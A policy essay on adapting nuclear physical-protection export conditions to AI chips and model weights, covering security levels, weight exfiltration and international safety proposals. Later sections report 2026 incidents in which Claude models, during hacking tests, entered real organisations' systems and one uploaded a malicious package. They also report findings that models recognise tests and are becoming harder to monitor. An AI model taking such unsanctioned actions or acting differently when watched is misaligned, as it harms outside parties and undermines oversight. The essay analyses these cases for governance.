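| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
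| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network cut off from the outside world, eight independent layers |

A chip supplier that asked for SL3 would improve on the nuclear standard in one respect, because it would give every host the same public description of the attacker. INFCIRC/225 leaves each state to write its own description, usually in secret.

However, RAND said its lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

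Later work has tried to make the report's security levels firmer. An essay by the same researchers for IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed a national effort to reach SL5. In March 2026 a non-profit task force published a first draft of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft builds on NIST 800-53, the catalogue of controls that the AI Diffusion Rule used. It is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

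The draft is not ready to serve as an export condition. It covers only the top level, and the network it describes has no outside connections. Such a network suits a company using a model for its own research better than one selling access to the public. The draft also lets the company decide which of its models need protection and has the company's own security chief approve the site. Under INFCIRC/225, the state sets the rules and checks the operator.

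In July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) still listed agreed security standards among the things the field lacked. Their paper, *AI Security Priorities*, proposed work to specify what SL3 to SL5 require and how to verify it. Some of them disclosed that they work for companies that would profit from such standards, but the SL5 draft is unfinished, which supports their point. A supplier that wanted to set a security condition now would have to use general rules such as FedRAMP High, the cloud-security tier in the AI Diffusion Rule. RAND lists compliance with FedRAMP High as only one of many measures for SL4.

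### What should set the level

Nuclear regulators sort material by type, weight and enrichment. The obvious equivalents for AI are the number of chips at a site, the amount of computation used to train a model, and what the model can do.

American officials have mostly based conditions on the number of chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, organisations in most countries could import up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence. An approved national operator could have up to 320,000 but had to meet strict security requirements. Suppliers know how many chips they sold, and visitors can count them.

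A chip count measures the size of a site better than the value of what it holds. Eight chips with 150 gigabytes of memory each can hold a model with one terabyte of weights. A site far below any likely threshold could therefore have weights that a foreign intelligence service badly wants, and a site with 20,000 chips might be used only for weather forecasting.

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, has the advantage of being a property of the model. If a company trains a model in one country and copies it to another, the copy stays in the same category. A limit on chips can miss a model with the same training compute, because a small site can reach that total by running for longer. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity. A cluster of 20,000 chips then reaches 10^26 operations in about 145 days, and a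 cluster of 2,000 reaches it in about four years.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. A developer can also train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Capability is closer to what matters, and Thiergart and colleagues use it to decide which models need SL5, but they let each company set the threshold. An export condition would need a common threshold, and testing a model's behaviour is much harder to standardise than weighing uranium.

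The three measures work better together. Suppliers could use chip counts to decide which sites to examine, and training compute to give a model a provisional category. Capability tests could then raise or lower that category. Suppliers would also have to revise the categories often, because a model that leads the field this year may be ordinary in two years. The nuclear limits have hardly changed in decades because plutonium stays as dangerous as it was.

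### What the host government would promise

Nuclear suppliers make the recipient's government responsible for protection. American chip rules put most of the duties on companies, but they sometimes involve government assurances too. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Saudi Arabia had to give such assurances to obtain advanced chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country's allowance for organisations without special approval would have doubled from 50,000 chips to 100,000 if its government gave assurances in a formal agreement with the United States.

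The draft rule that Alper and Nellis described would have made assurances a general requirement. Firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have had to provide them, and American officials might also have visited installations of up to 200,000 chips. The draft did not cover model weights. The Commerce Department withdrew it within days, according to *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), leaving a set of separate deals. When the department approved chips for G42 and Humain, its export-control bureau was still discussing the security requirements with the two companies, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

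Unlike a company, a host government can check job applicants against police and intelligence records, warn operators about foreign spies and prosecute thieves. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5, and RAND expected operators to need help from the national security community.

In the United States, that help would come from the government that sets the export conditions, but in another country it would come from the host's intelligence services, which would learn how the operator protects the weights and might want the weights for themselves. At the highest level, a foreign operator may have to choose between doing without the help and showing its defences to a service that might try to steal the weights.

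A useful assurance would therefore need the government to promise both that it will help protect the weights and that it will not seize them or force the operator to hand them over. Nuclear suppliers get the equivalent of the second promise through the ban on explosive use, and IAEA inspectors check compliance.

### A clause for 20,000 chips

Suppose a state hosts a data centre with 20,000 advanced chips. An American company keeps the weights of a leading model there, one terabyte in all, and serves customers in the region over the internet. If suppliers put those weights in the strictest category and adapted the wording of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in Annex C, they might arrive at this clause:

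> (a) The operator shall keep the weights in a highly protected area with a physical barrier, few entrances and constant surveillance.
>
> (b) Only people whom the authorities have found trustworthy may enter. Guards shall be able to summon a response force at once.
>
> (c) Before any move to another site, the sender, recipient and carrier shall agree who is responsible at each stage. Escorts shall watch the shipment throughout.
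>
> (d) The host government shall enforce these measures and name the agency that would lead the recovery of stolen weights.

The clause would protect the chips reasonably well, because they are physical objects that a thief has to carry past the guards and that the operator can count afterwards. Paragraph (b) would also help protect the weights, since RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

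Paragraph (a) fails against a remote attack because customers need a data connection to the model, and that connection runs through the barrier. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can send one terabyte in about 13 minutes, and guards watching the doors would not see the transfer.

| Speed at which data can leave | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
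| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years |

A cap on outgoing data protects model weights as a thick wall protects uranium, by delaying a thief until someone can respond. Thiergart and colleagues want the hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if a thief has taken over the software undetected.

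RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about caps on outgoing data, with some considering them very useful and cheap in practice and others thinking them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Whether a cap is practical depends largely on the site. A research centre may need to send out little more than results. At a busy public service, of the kind covered by the AI Diffusion Rule, ordinary answers could exceed any useful cap, so the operator would also have to check what was leaving.

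Paragraph (c) is written for shipments that move from one place to another. An operator who sends weights over a network creates a second copy, which no escort can accompany. The SL5 draft partly restores the nuclear arrangement by requiring transfers above the data cap to travel on encrypted disks, which couriers can carry and hand over. Companies that train one model across several sites would find this slow and perhaps unworkable.

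Paragraph (d) is the weakest fit for AI. Recovering stolen HEU takes it away from the thief, but police who seize a disk of stolen weights cannot know how many other copies exist. By 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and RAND thought there was arguably a second case. The agency named in paragraph (d) could investigate and warn others, but it could not restore the owner's control of the weights.

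### A theft that nobody misses

A safeguards inspector can discover that nuclear fuel is missing by counting it, but this would not work for stolen model weights, because the thief copies them and leaves the originals in place. The only evidence may be in the records of network traffic or staff access, and state-backed intruders often go undiscovered for years. A clause for AI would therefore need to require detailed logs that an intruder cannot alter, and prompt notice to the supplier and the model's owner when something looks wrong. Annex C has no real counterpart to either duty.

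Because AI models can be copied, one careless host also matters more than it does with nuclear material. A thief who robs a badly guarded reactor gets only the fuel there, while one who breaks into a badly guarded data centre gets the entire model, however well other sites protect their copies. If a company keeps copies in ten countries and each has an independent 2% chance of losing its copy in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18%. Suppliers would gain little from strict terms for nine hosts if the tenth had none.

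Security at the company's own offices matters as well. According to *Security*, a presentation from the research organisation FAR.AI, some weights were still on researchers' own machines, although developers were increasingly keeping them only in data centres. An export condition on the foreign site would not cover a researcher's laptop in California.

Like its weights, the methods and know-how behind a model are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to cover this knowledge, some of which a thief could learn from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Nuclear suppliers similarly ask buyers of enrichment plants to protect the technology. In AI, however, much of the know-how is in the heads of people who change jobs, and a cap on outgoing data doesn't stop them from taking it with them.

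### When the thief is a state

Physical protection works best when the thief is weaker than the state guarding the material. A government can send soldiers against a dozen armed men, but the most likely thief of a leading AI model may be a foreign intelligence service with more money and skill than the host. Such a service can also attack without sending anyone across the border. RAND examined 38 methods of attack, including eight that probably only state hackers could carry out.

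It would be unreasonable to punish a small host for failing to stop the world's best hackers. A supplier could ask the host to meet SL3, which covers criminals and insiders, and keep models that need SL5 elsewhere. The supplier's own government could also try to deter other states from stealing models. But Gekker and colleagues found that the United States had not made clear how it would respond to such a theft. They expected that it could usually identify the attacker, though proving the case in public would be harder.

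The host government may also want the weights. IAEA inspectors check whether countries divert nuclear material from their reactors, but AI has no counterpart to them, and an inventory count would not reveal that a government had copied the weights. RAND mostly assumed a foreign thief in its analysis, and warned that operators would find weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

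Engineers may eventually reduce this danger. With confidential computing, a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Commercial versions are not yet strong enough. Thiergart and colleagues point out that their makers do not claim to protect against physical attack. A host government can take as long as it needs to dismantle a chip. Until that changes, a supplier that distrusts the host would do better to keep the weights out of the country than to ask for stronger physical protection.

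### What visits could find

The on-site reviews in the VEU programme suggest that suppliers may get into data centres more easily than into nuclear sites, but inspecting a data centre would be harder. A nuclear team can inspect a fence in an afternoon and expect to find the same fence next year, whereas a data centre operator may change its software and access rights every day, so a good result can be out of date within a week. Visitors would also learn little just by watching. For SL3, RAND recommends an outside team that attacks the system as a real thief would, with substantial funding and access to the design and code. Such a team would learn exactly where the defences are weak, which makes the testers a target for spies and gives the operator the same reason for secrecy that French officials gave in 1974.

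Gekker and colleagues say that methods for auditing AI companies still need development. Chips could eventually handle part of the auditing. The SL5 draft calls for hardware that can prove its identity and show that it is running only approved code. If the proof were reliable, a supplier could check a site every day from abroad. Nuclear suppliers have never had anything comparable for guards and alarms. But such checks would not detect an employee who photographs a screen, and the supplier would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chip.

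### What carries over from reactors

The nuclear model depends on hosts wanting to stop thieves, and most hosts of data centres want that too. A state that spends billions on AI does not want a rival or a criminal gang to steal the result. An operator that loses a customer's model to thieves will struggle to attract other customers. A supplier can therefore usually ask for better security against outside thieves without opposing the host's aims.

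That interest is strongest when the operator owns the model. In the example of the 20,000 chips, the weights belong to an American company, which would bear most of the loss. The operator might reasonably spend less on protection than the owner would like, and the host government might spend even less. But the owner can write security terms into its contract, send its own engineers, and withdraw the model if the operator neglects those terms. Nuclear suppliers rarely have a private partner with as much to lose and as much technical skill.

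Large data centres are also hard to hide, because a site with 20,000 advanced chips draws tens of megawatts of power. A country is likely to have only a few of them, so a supplier could plausibly visit every one each year. Listing large chip clusters would also be easier than tracking nuclear material, which GAO found American agencies struggling to do. But the list would not include a copy of a model's weights on a small server.

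### Leverage after delivery

Nuclear suppliers lose much of their influence once they have delivered the fuel. Chips also work for years after a sale, but chip owners depend on their suppliers in more ways than fuel buyers do.

| What the supplier withholds | When the host feels it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New and replacement chips | Over several years | The chips already delivered keep working. |
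| Software support | Over months | Systems without security updates are easier to break into. |
| Rented computing in the supplier's own data centres | At once | It affects only customers who rent. |
| Access to a leading model, and later versions of it | At once | The host may switch to another model. |

Refusing to replace failed chips would put pressure on the host only slowly. If 5% of the 20,000 chips failed each year, the host would still have about 17,100 after three years. Refusing to sell the next generation would hurt more, because a data centre that cannot buy newer chips gradually becomes uncompetitive. As with BR2's fuel, the best time to demand security improvements is when the host has an order pending.

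Ending software support is a particularly poor way to enforce a security condition. RAND's lower security levels call for regular updates because thieves often exploit flaws that a available patch would fix. A supplier that withheld updates from a careless operator would make the theft it feared more likely. It could withhold only new features and keep sending security updates, but that would put less pressure on the operator.

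A supplier has the most control when it rents out chips, because it keeps them and can close an account within minutes. Chip makers could also build some control into the chips they sell, which nuclear suppliers cannot do with fuel. Under the withdrawn draft rule, buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could have avoided a licence if they used software that prevented the chips from being linked into a larger cluster and the exporter monitored them. But a host that fears a remote shutdown may look for chips from another country, and hackers could attack any channel used for remote control.

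All these measures have to come before a theft, because a thief who hands back stolen weights may still have copies. Suppliers would therefore need to act on poor security even when nothing has been stolen, which paragraph 17 of the nuclear guidelines barely provides for. They could agree, for example, to withhold new chips from an operator that fails a security test until it passes.

### The pull of Chinese open-weight models

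A host may not need the supplier's model, because many developers, especially in China, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest American models by some months. A government that dislikes American terms can run an open-weight model in its own data centre without giving assurances or accepting visits.

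This weakens model suppliers more than chip suppliers. Open-weight models still need chips, and a host that runs one itself may want more of them. Suppliers of American chips can attach conditions as long as those chips are better than Chinese ones or easier to get in large numbers. But they will find it harder to justify a condition on model security if the host plans to run only models that anyone can download.

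RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model's weights once those weights are public. Nuclear suppliers' controls on technology similarly exempt information in the public domain. But a host that trains an open-weight model further on its own data creates new, unpublished weights, which may be worth protecting if they add a dangerous ability.

How much security a supplier can ask for therefore depends on how many months its model is ahead of open-weight ones. A host will accept costly security for a model far better than anything it can download, but not for one it could soon match for free. The lead also determines how much harm a theft could do, because a thief gains little from weights that are no better than public ones. Strict conditions are easiest to justify and to obtain when the supplier's model is well ahead, and the supplier would need to relax them as open-weight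 models catch up.

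## Whether the model works for AI safety conditions

A data centre operator can protect a model's weights from theft and still cause serious harm with them. It may offer a model that helps customers make weapons, or run an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) that breaks into other people's computers. Nuclear trade also offers a precedent for safety conditions against such harm, but it is weaker than the precedent for security conditions.

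### What nuclear suppliers already ask

Since the 1970s, nuclear suppliers have made access depend on how recipients run their facilities, and buyers in dozens of countries have accepted this. A government that lets a foreign supplier ask how its nuclear facilities are guarded can't easily claim that every condition on conduct violates its sovereignty, so it has to object to the particular condition.

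Some of the suppliers' conditions also go beyond theft. Criterion 6(a)(vi) reserves enrichment and reprocessing plants for buyers that have committed to the IAEA's safety standards. In paragraph 15 of the 2016 guidelines, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group recognise the importance of building safety features into every kind of facility on the trigger list. Paragraph 7(a) limits how a buyer may run an enrichment plant. Suppliers should seek a legally binding promise that nobody will modify or operate the plant to enrich uranium above 20%, and should try to design it so that nobody can. The United States also sets a condition on daily operation by requiring BR2's operator to promise to give up HEU.

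A chip supplier could copy the structure of 6(a)(vi) by requiring the host government to commit to agreed AI safety standards before a very large data centre received its chips. Buyers of small clusters would not have to make this commitment, just as buyers of ordinary reactors do not. The supplier's officials would only have to confirm that the commitment existed, which takes much less work than examining a model.

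The accidents of 2026 are a further reason to think that containing AI agents is closer to guarding a reactor than to running one safely. Nuclear suppliers want physical protection to prevent "unauthorised use and handling". An AI agent that goes beyond its instructions and enters another organisation's computers is also doing something that neither the operator nor the supplier authorised. Containing the agent takes barriers similar to those that keep out a thief, and the operator wants both to hold.

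The precedent is narrow, however. Few countries import enrichment plants, and under 6(a)(vi) the supplier doesn't have to check that the buyer follows the standards. The precedent supports asking a government to join an existing safety system, but AI has no such system with worldwide membership. The 20% limit restricts how the plant operates, but its purpose is to keep the plant from making bomb material. A chip supplier could cite the limit to justify a ban on training models to design weapons, but it would be less convincing as support for a rule that every new model must pass a safety test.

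### Chips for Peace

The proposal that draws most openly on nuclear history is by Cullen O'Keefe, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, took the name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states that made three commitments:

- Each member would regulate its own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes.
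- Members that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- Members would together keep high-risk AI from states outside the group, partly through export controls on chips.

Suppose a member hosts a data centre with 20,000 advanced chips, where a local company trains a leading model. The government already monitors the largest users of computing power, so it knows about the project. Before release, the company or an outside body tests the model for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen. If the model has none, only the country's own laws apply; otherwise, common rules determine whether and how the company may release it. O'Keefe expects that basic safeguards and ordinary law enforcement will often be enough.

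A central organisation would write the standards, and members would put them into national law. The organisation's experts and other members would check how well each country did so. A country that let its companies ignore the rules could lose its membership, and therefore its access to leading chips and software.

Chips in this plan play the role that HEU plays in nuclear control, because both are scarce inputs that suppliers can withhold. The plan also copies the nuclear bargain in which states accept restraint in return for access to peaceful technology. It borrows less from physical protection. The closest counterpart is the security standards that members would impose on anyone holding advanced models.

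O'Keefe raises several objections to the plan. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses but AI chips have many, so a state that lost access to the chips would suffer in ways unrelated to its offence. Nuclear inspectors needed decades to develop their methods. Governments may regulate their national champions leniently, or build advanced models themselves, and they would find their own projects harder to regulate than private ones. Some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short. More generous sharing is also risky, because a state could accept chips and model weights and then leave the group with them.

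The threat of expulsion may be the weakest part of this model. Nuclear suppliers waived full safeguards for India because it was an important partner, and chip suppliers would probably hesitate to cut off an ally whose safety regulator was merely lenient. China's attempt to build an independent chip industry could also give an expelled state another source of chips.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

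*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses aviation as its main precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If the American aviation authority finds that a country falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. Countries therefore have a strong reason to maintain a competent regulator, even though the UN agency cannot punish them.

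Under the proposal for AI, states would create an organisation to audit each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and to certify countries rather than companies. Members could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries. They could also refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from those countries. This would put pressure on countries both as buyers of chips and as sellers of products, whereas nuclear suppliers put pressure on them only as buyers.

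The authors sketched a licensing system that a certified country might have to run.

| Who needs a licence | Suggested threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, for each advanced model | More than 10^24 operations in training | Describe the project in advance, assess the model's risks and deploy it under the regulator's rules |
| AI companies | A set amount of computing, not specified | Show that their systems are secure and that they have followed past rules |
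| Data centres and their operators | More than 1,000 advanced chips | Account for chips, protect models, refuse unlicensed customers and report training of advanced models |

Such a standard can quickly become outdated. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% use, a data centre with 1,000 chips reaches 10^24 operations in about 29 days, and one with 20,000 chips in about a day and a half. The rule would now cover a lot of routine work. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold.

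Unlike the IAEA, the proposed organisation would leave national regulators to deal with the companies, and foreign inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. Nuclear physical protection already relies on national regulators in much the same way, so the proposal is closer to it than to IAEA safeguards.

Its most original feature is that a country could have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to become certified. Suppliers usually need political will to punish a violation, which is why paragraph 17 of the nuclear guidelines achieves so little. Here the punishment would follow automatically, and governments would need political will to prevent it. However, such an agreement would be harder to start, and if one large market left, others might follow.

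Powerful states might also use the organisation to learn about their rivals' models. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have gained technical secrets through the IAEA. Few small countries could afford a regulator able to assess advanced AI, so the organisation could monitor companies for them at their request.

The import ban would be harder to enforce than its aviation counterpart. Officials can turn away an aircraft at an airport, but they may not be able to tell whether a foreign factory used an uncertified model to design its goods. The restriction on chips is simpler and could work without the import ban, but dropping the ban would mean losing influence over countries that already have enough chips.

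Recent proposals for international conditions differ on how to secure them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a treaty under which developers above a computing threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of government safety institutes could pause a project if it found the risk unacceptable. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommended partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and better access to AI applications to make the United States more attractive as a partner. A government trying to attract partners has a reason to keep its conditions light.

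### No agreed standard to cite

When suppliers negotiated the physical-protection clause in 1975, they already had an IAEA text to use. The nearest equivalent for AI safety is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter must assess severe risks, decide what level of risk is acceptable, reduce the risk to that level and report serious incidents.

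A chip supplier could adopt these duties without writing its own. But buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia did not negotiate the code as governments, whereas many importing countries helped to write INFCIRC/225. The code is also for companies that develop models, so it would not specify what a government should enforce or what a data-centre owner should require of customers who rent its chips. Each developer also has considerable freedom to decide which risks are acceptable.

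A condition that relied on a recipient's own laws could miss the recipient's most dangerous projects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, the clearest being in the EU's AI Act. Physical-protection agreements also concentrate on civilian material. But an operator can switch a cluster of chips from civilian to military work without physically moving it.

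Another candidate is the company safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for and which safeguards each would require. These frameworks are more specific than most laws, but companies write the standards they have to meet. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, revises its framework as its models improve. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps create new biological or chemical weapons. Such changes may be sensible, but a condition is of little use to a supplier if the recipient can rewrite it.

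Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is a more basic problem. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

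Supporters of safety conditions can reply that the nuclear standard also began modestly. The 1978 guidelines merely took the IAEA's recommendations into account, and suppliers made the link firmer 35 years later. AI suppliers could likewise start with the duties in the European code and tighten them as knowledge improves. This is reasonable for duties such as reporting incidents, but less convincing for the behaviour of models, because experts in 1975 already knew how to protect nuclear material, while experts today don't yet know how to make models behave reliably.

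### What the recipient would give up

A reactor operator that spends money to guard its fuel properly benefits directly, because it keeps the fuel. An AI company that delays a model for three months of testing may lose customers to a competitor. The company bears the whole cost of the delay, but most of the people it protects live elsewhere, since a pathogen made with the model's help could cause harm in any country.

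Its government may share that interest in speed. O'Keefe warns that states could loosen their laws to attract investment and skilled workers. A host that wants a supplier's help in preventing theft may therefore resist its advice to slow down.

Common conditions would remove part of this conflict. If every data centre with American chips has to test its models, none falls behind the others by testing. Nuclear suppliers applied the same reasoning to themselves when they agreed on common terms of sale. But the conditions would not bind a company that used Chinese chips.

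Suppliers could also reward compliance. O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to advanced models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash, and wants the receiving countries to say what would attract them. A country with little AI industry might gladly accept strict rules in return. These incentives would appeal less to a state that is spending billions to compete with American companies, even though its models would most need testing.

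BR2 shows that recipients sometimes accept a condition that works against their interests. Its operator promised to change fuel because it needed HEU in the meantime. But the law's exception for reactors without a suitable new fuel has let BR2 keep using HEU so far. A safety condition with a similar exception, such as "when reliable tests exist", could let a recipient continue unchanged for years.

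The conflict of interest also varies by duty. No operator wants its agent to break into a customer's bank account, and a company known for such accidents would lose business. The operator's interests diverge from the supplier's when the harm falls on strangers, or when a safeguard makes the model less useful to paying customers.

### Judging a model's conduct

Visitors to a reactor can look at a fence and set off its alarm, but those at a data centre have to use tests and other indirect evidence to infer what a model will do for a customer next month.

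Anthropic's risk report is a detailed attempt at such an inference. A large part of it concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The company built its case from eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely. Its evidence included experience with earlier models, how it trained the new ones, and tests of their behaviour.

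Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

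An export official would find it hard to use a finding that a model is safe because it is weak, since that offers little assurance about the stronger model that replaces it. The supplier would have to repeat the assessment every few months, and the evidence might get less reliable as the models improved.

Anthropic's report listed as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that models often suspect that someone is testing them and that oversight is becoming harder.

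Outside reviewers also depend on what the company will show them. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

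A foreign company would have even more reason for secrecy, because the supplier's government would ask it to open its research to people from the country where its main competitors are based. The company would worry that inspectors might reveal how to build its product as well as how to attack its site.

Rival AI developers can still accept the same reviewer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed that leading developers give embedded evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. He cited bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea.

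Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and holds no power that Anthropic cannot take away. The last criticism is strong when a company invites evaluators voluntarily. An export condition would largely address it, because a company that dismissed its evaluators would risk its next delivery of chips. But the condition would not create more qualified evaluators or make them more independent.

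Suppliers could avoid some of the difficulty by checking what people do rather than what a model will do. Visitors can check whether an operator ran the tests it promised, kept the results and gave someone the authority to stop a release. American nuclear teams could similarly ask whether guards had practised with the police. But an operator can follow every procedure and still release a harmful model if the tests measure the wrong thing. Cotra points out that training may teach a model only to do well on the tests that companies report.

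### Suppliers that have the same accidents

If American officials asked a foreign data centre to keep its AI agents under control, the operator could ask about several events of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

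The company's first search for cases covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of tests that also had internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff discovered that group, which contained an incident from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A less well-equipped operator could easily miss such an event.

Government testers at the UK's AISI had a similar accident when they deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Both AISI's incident and Anthropic's own happened with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off for testing, so the figure does not show how often the public version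 would misbehave.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. AISI cites METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra notes that after the year's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

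Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can answer a charge of double standards because they make the same promises when they import. An AI supplier could give the same answer only if it set a safety rule at home before asking foreign buyers to follow it. Under O'Keefe's plan, every member, including the United States, would first regulate its own developers.

A supplier does not need a perfect record, however. Some nuclear suppliers helped set conditions for others while they had no rules requiring armed guards themselves. Buyers can fairly expect a supplier to accept the same duty and correct its failures. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) gives an example. After its accident, the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them.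 It resumed most of its testing within two months of reporting the accident.

The accidents also complicate the usual demand for more testing. If suppliers required every recipient to test dangerous abilities with safeguards switched off, a test could go wrong in more places. Suppliers might do better to require tests at a few well-protected centres, or to let an international body run them for countries that lack the skills.

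### Which safety duties come closest

A safety duty most resembles physical protection when the recipient also wants the result, visitors can check it, and the recipient can still use what it bought as it likes. This section ranks six possible duties by how closely they resemble physical protection, not by importance. Some near the bottom might prevent the most harm.

| Rank | Duty | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
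|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name an authority responsible for AI safety | The agencies that a recipient identifies under Annex C |
| 2 | Report serious incidents | The duty to inform other states of a theft |
| 3 | Contain models during development and testing | Barriers, alarms and guards |
| 4 | Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Exercises and inspections at nuclear sites |
| 5 | Keep effective safeguards on models in use | Commitment to IAEA safety standards |
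| 6 | Limit training or deployment | The 20% limit at enrichment plants |

Naming an authority comes first because it is almost a copy of an existing nuclear request. It requires very little of the host, and the supplier can check it with a telephone call. The named authority may not be competent, but the supplier will know whom to ask when an AI agent in that country attacks a hospital's computers.

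The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material also offers a direct model for reporting incidents. It requires a state to inform other states that appear to be affected when someone steals nuclear material. A similar duty for AI companies would let suppliers and victims act early and help other operators correct the same mistake. It would be a little harder to enforce than a requirement to name an authority, because a company may stay silent to protect its reputation or, as Anthropic's searches showed, may not know what happened. Suppliers could encourage honest reporting by promising not to withhold chips over a first incident that the operator reports promptly.

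Containment is the condition most similar in substance to physical protection. An operator separates the test network from the internet, monitors the model and stops it if it gets out. An outside team can test the barrier by trying to get through it, and the operator loses no sales by keeping the barrier closed. Containment ranks below reporting only because the nuclear rules on barriers are designed to keep people away from the material, and suppliers have not yet agreed on a standard for barriers that must keep a model in. AISI's recent changes could help them write one.

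Testing before release fits the nuclear precedent less closely. A supplier can confirm that tests took place, but their results are uncertain and running them takes the company time. The recipient still makes the final decision, much as a host may ignore a visiting nuclear team's recommendations. Suppliers might therefore get recipients to agree to testing more easily if they asked for the results and did not claim a right to block the release.

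A condition that requires safeguards on models in use starts to regulate the recipient's ordinary business. The operator would have to refuse some requests from paying customers, keep doing so after each update, and find out whether people were getting round the restrictions. Criterion 6(a)(vi) is a precedent for asking the host government to commit to a standard for this work, but not for having a supplier's officials decide whether a particular model is safe enough.

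The nuclear model fits limits on training or deployment least well, although these are not the hardest conditions to check. Suppliers can count chips, and an operator's records can show how much computing a project used. The 20% limit on enrichment also provides a formal model for a ceiling on operation. But an enrichment plant can make fuel for ordinary power reactors well below that limit, so the buyer keeps most of what it paid for. An AI company barred from training a larger model, or from releasing the one it has, loses the main benefit of its chips. The restriction is also based on what might happen in authorised use, and nothing in the guidelines lets a nuclear supplier shut down a safeguarded, well-guarded reactor for that reason.
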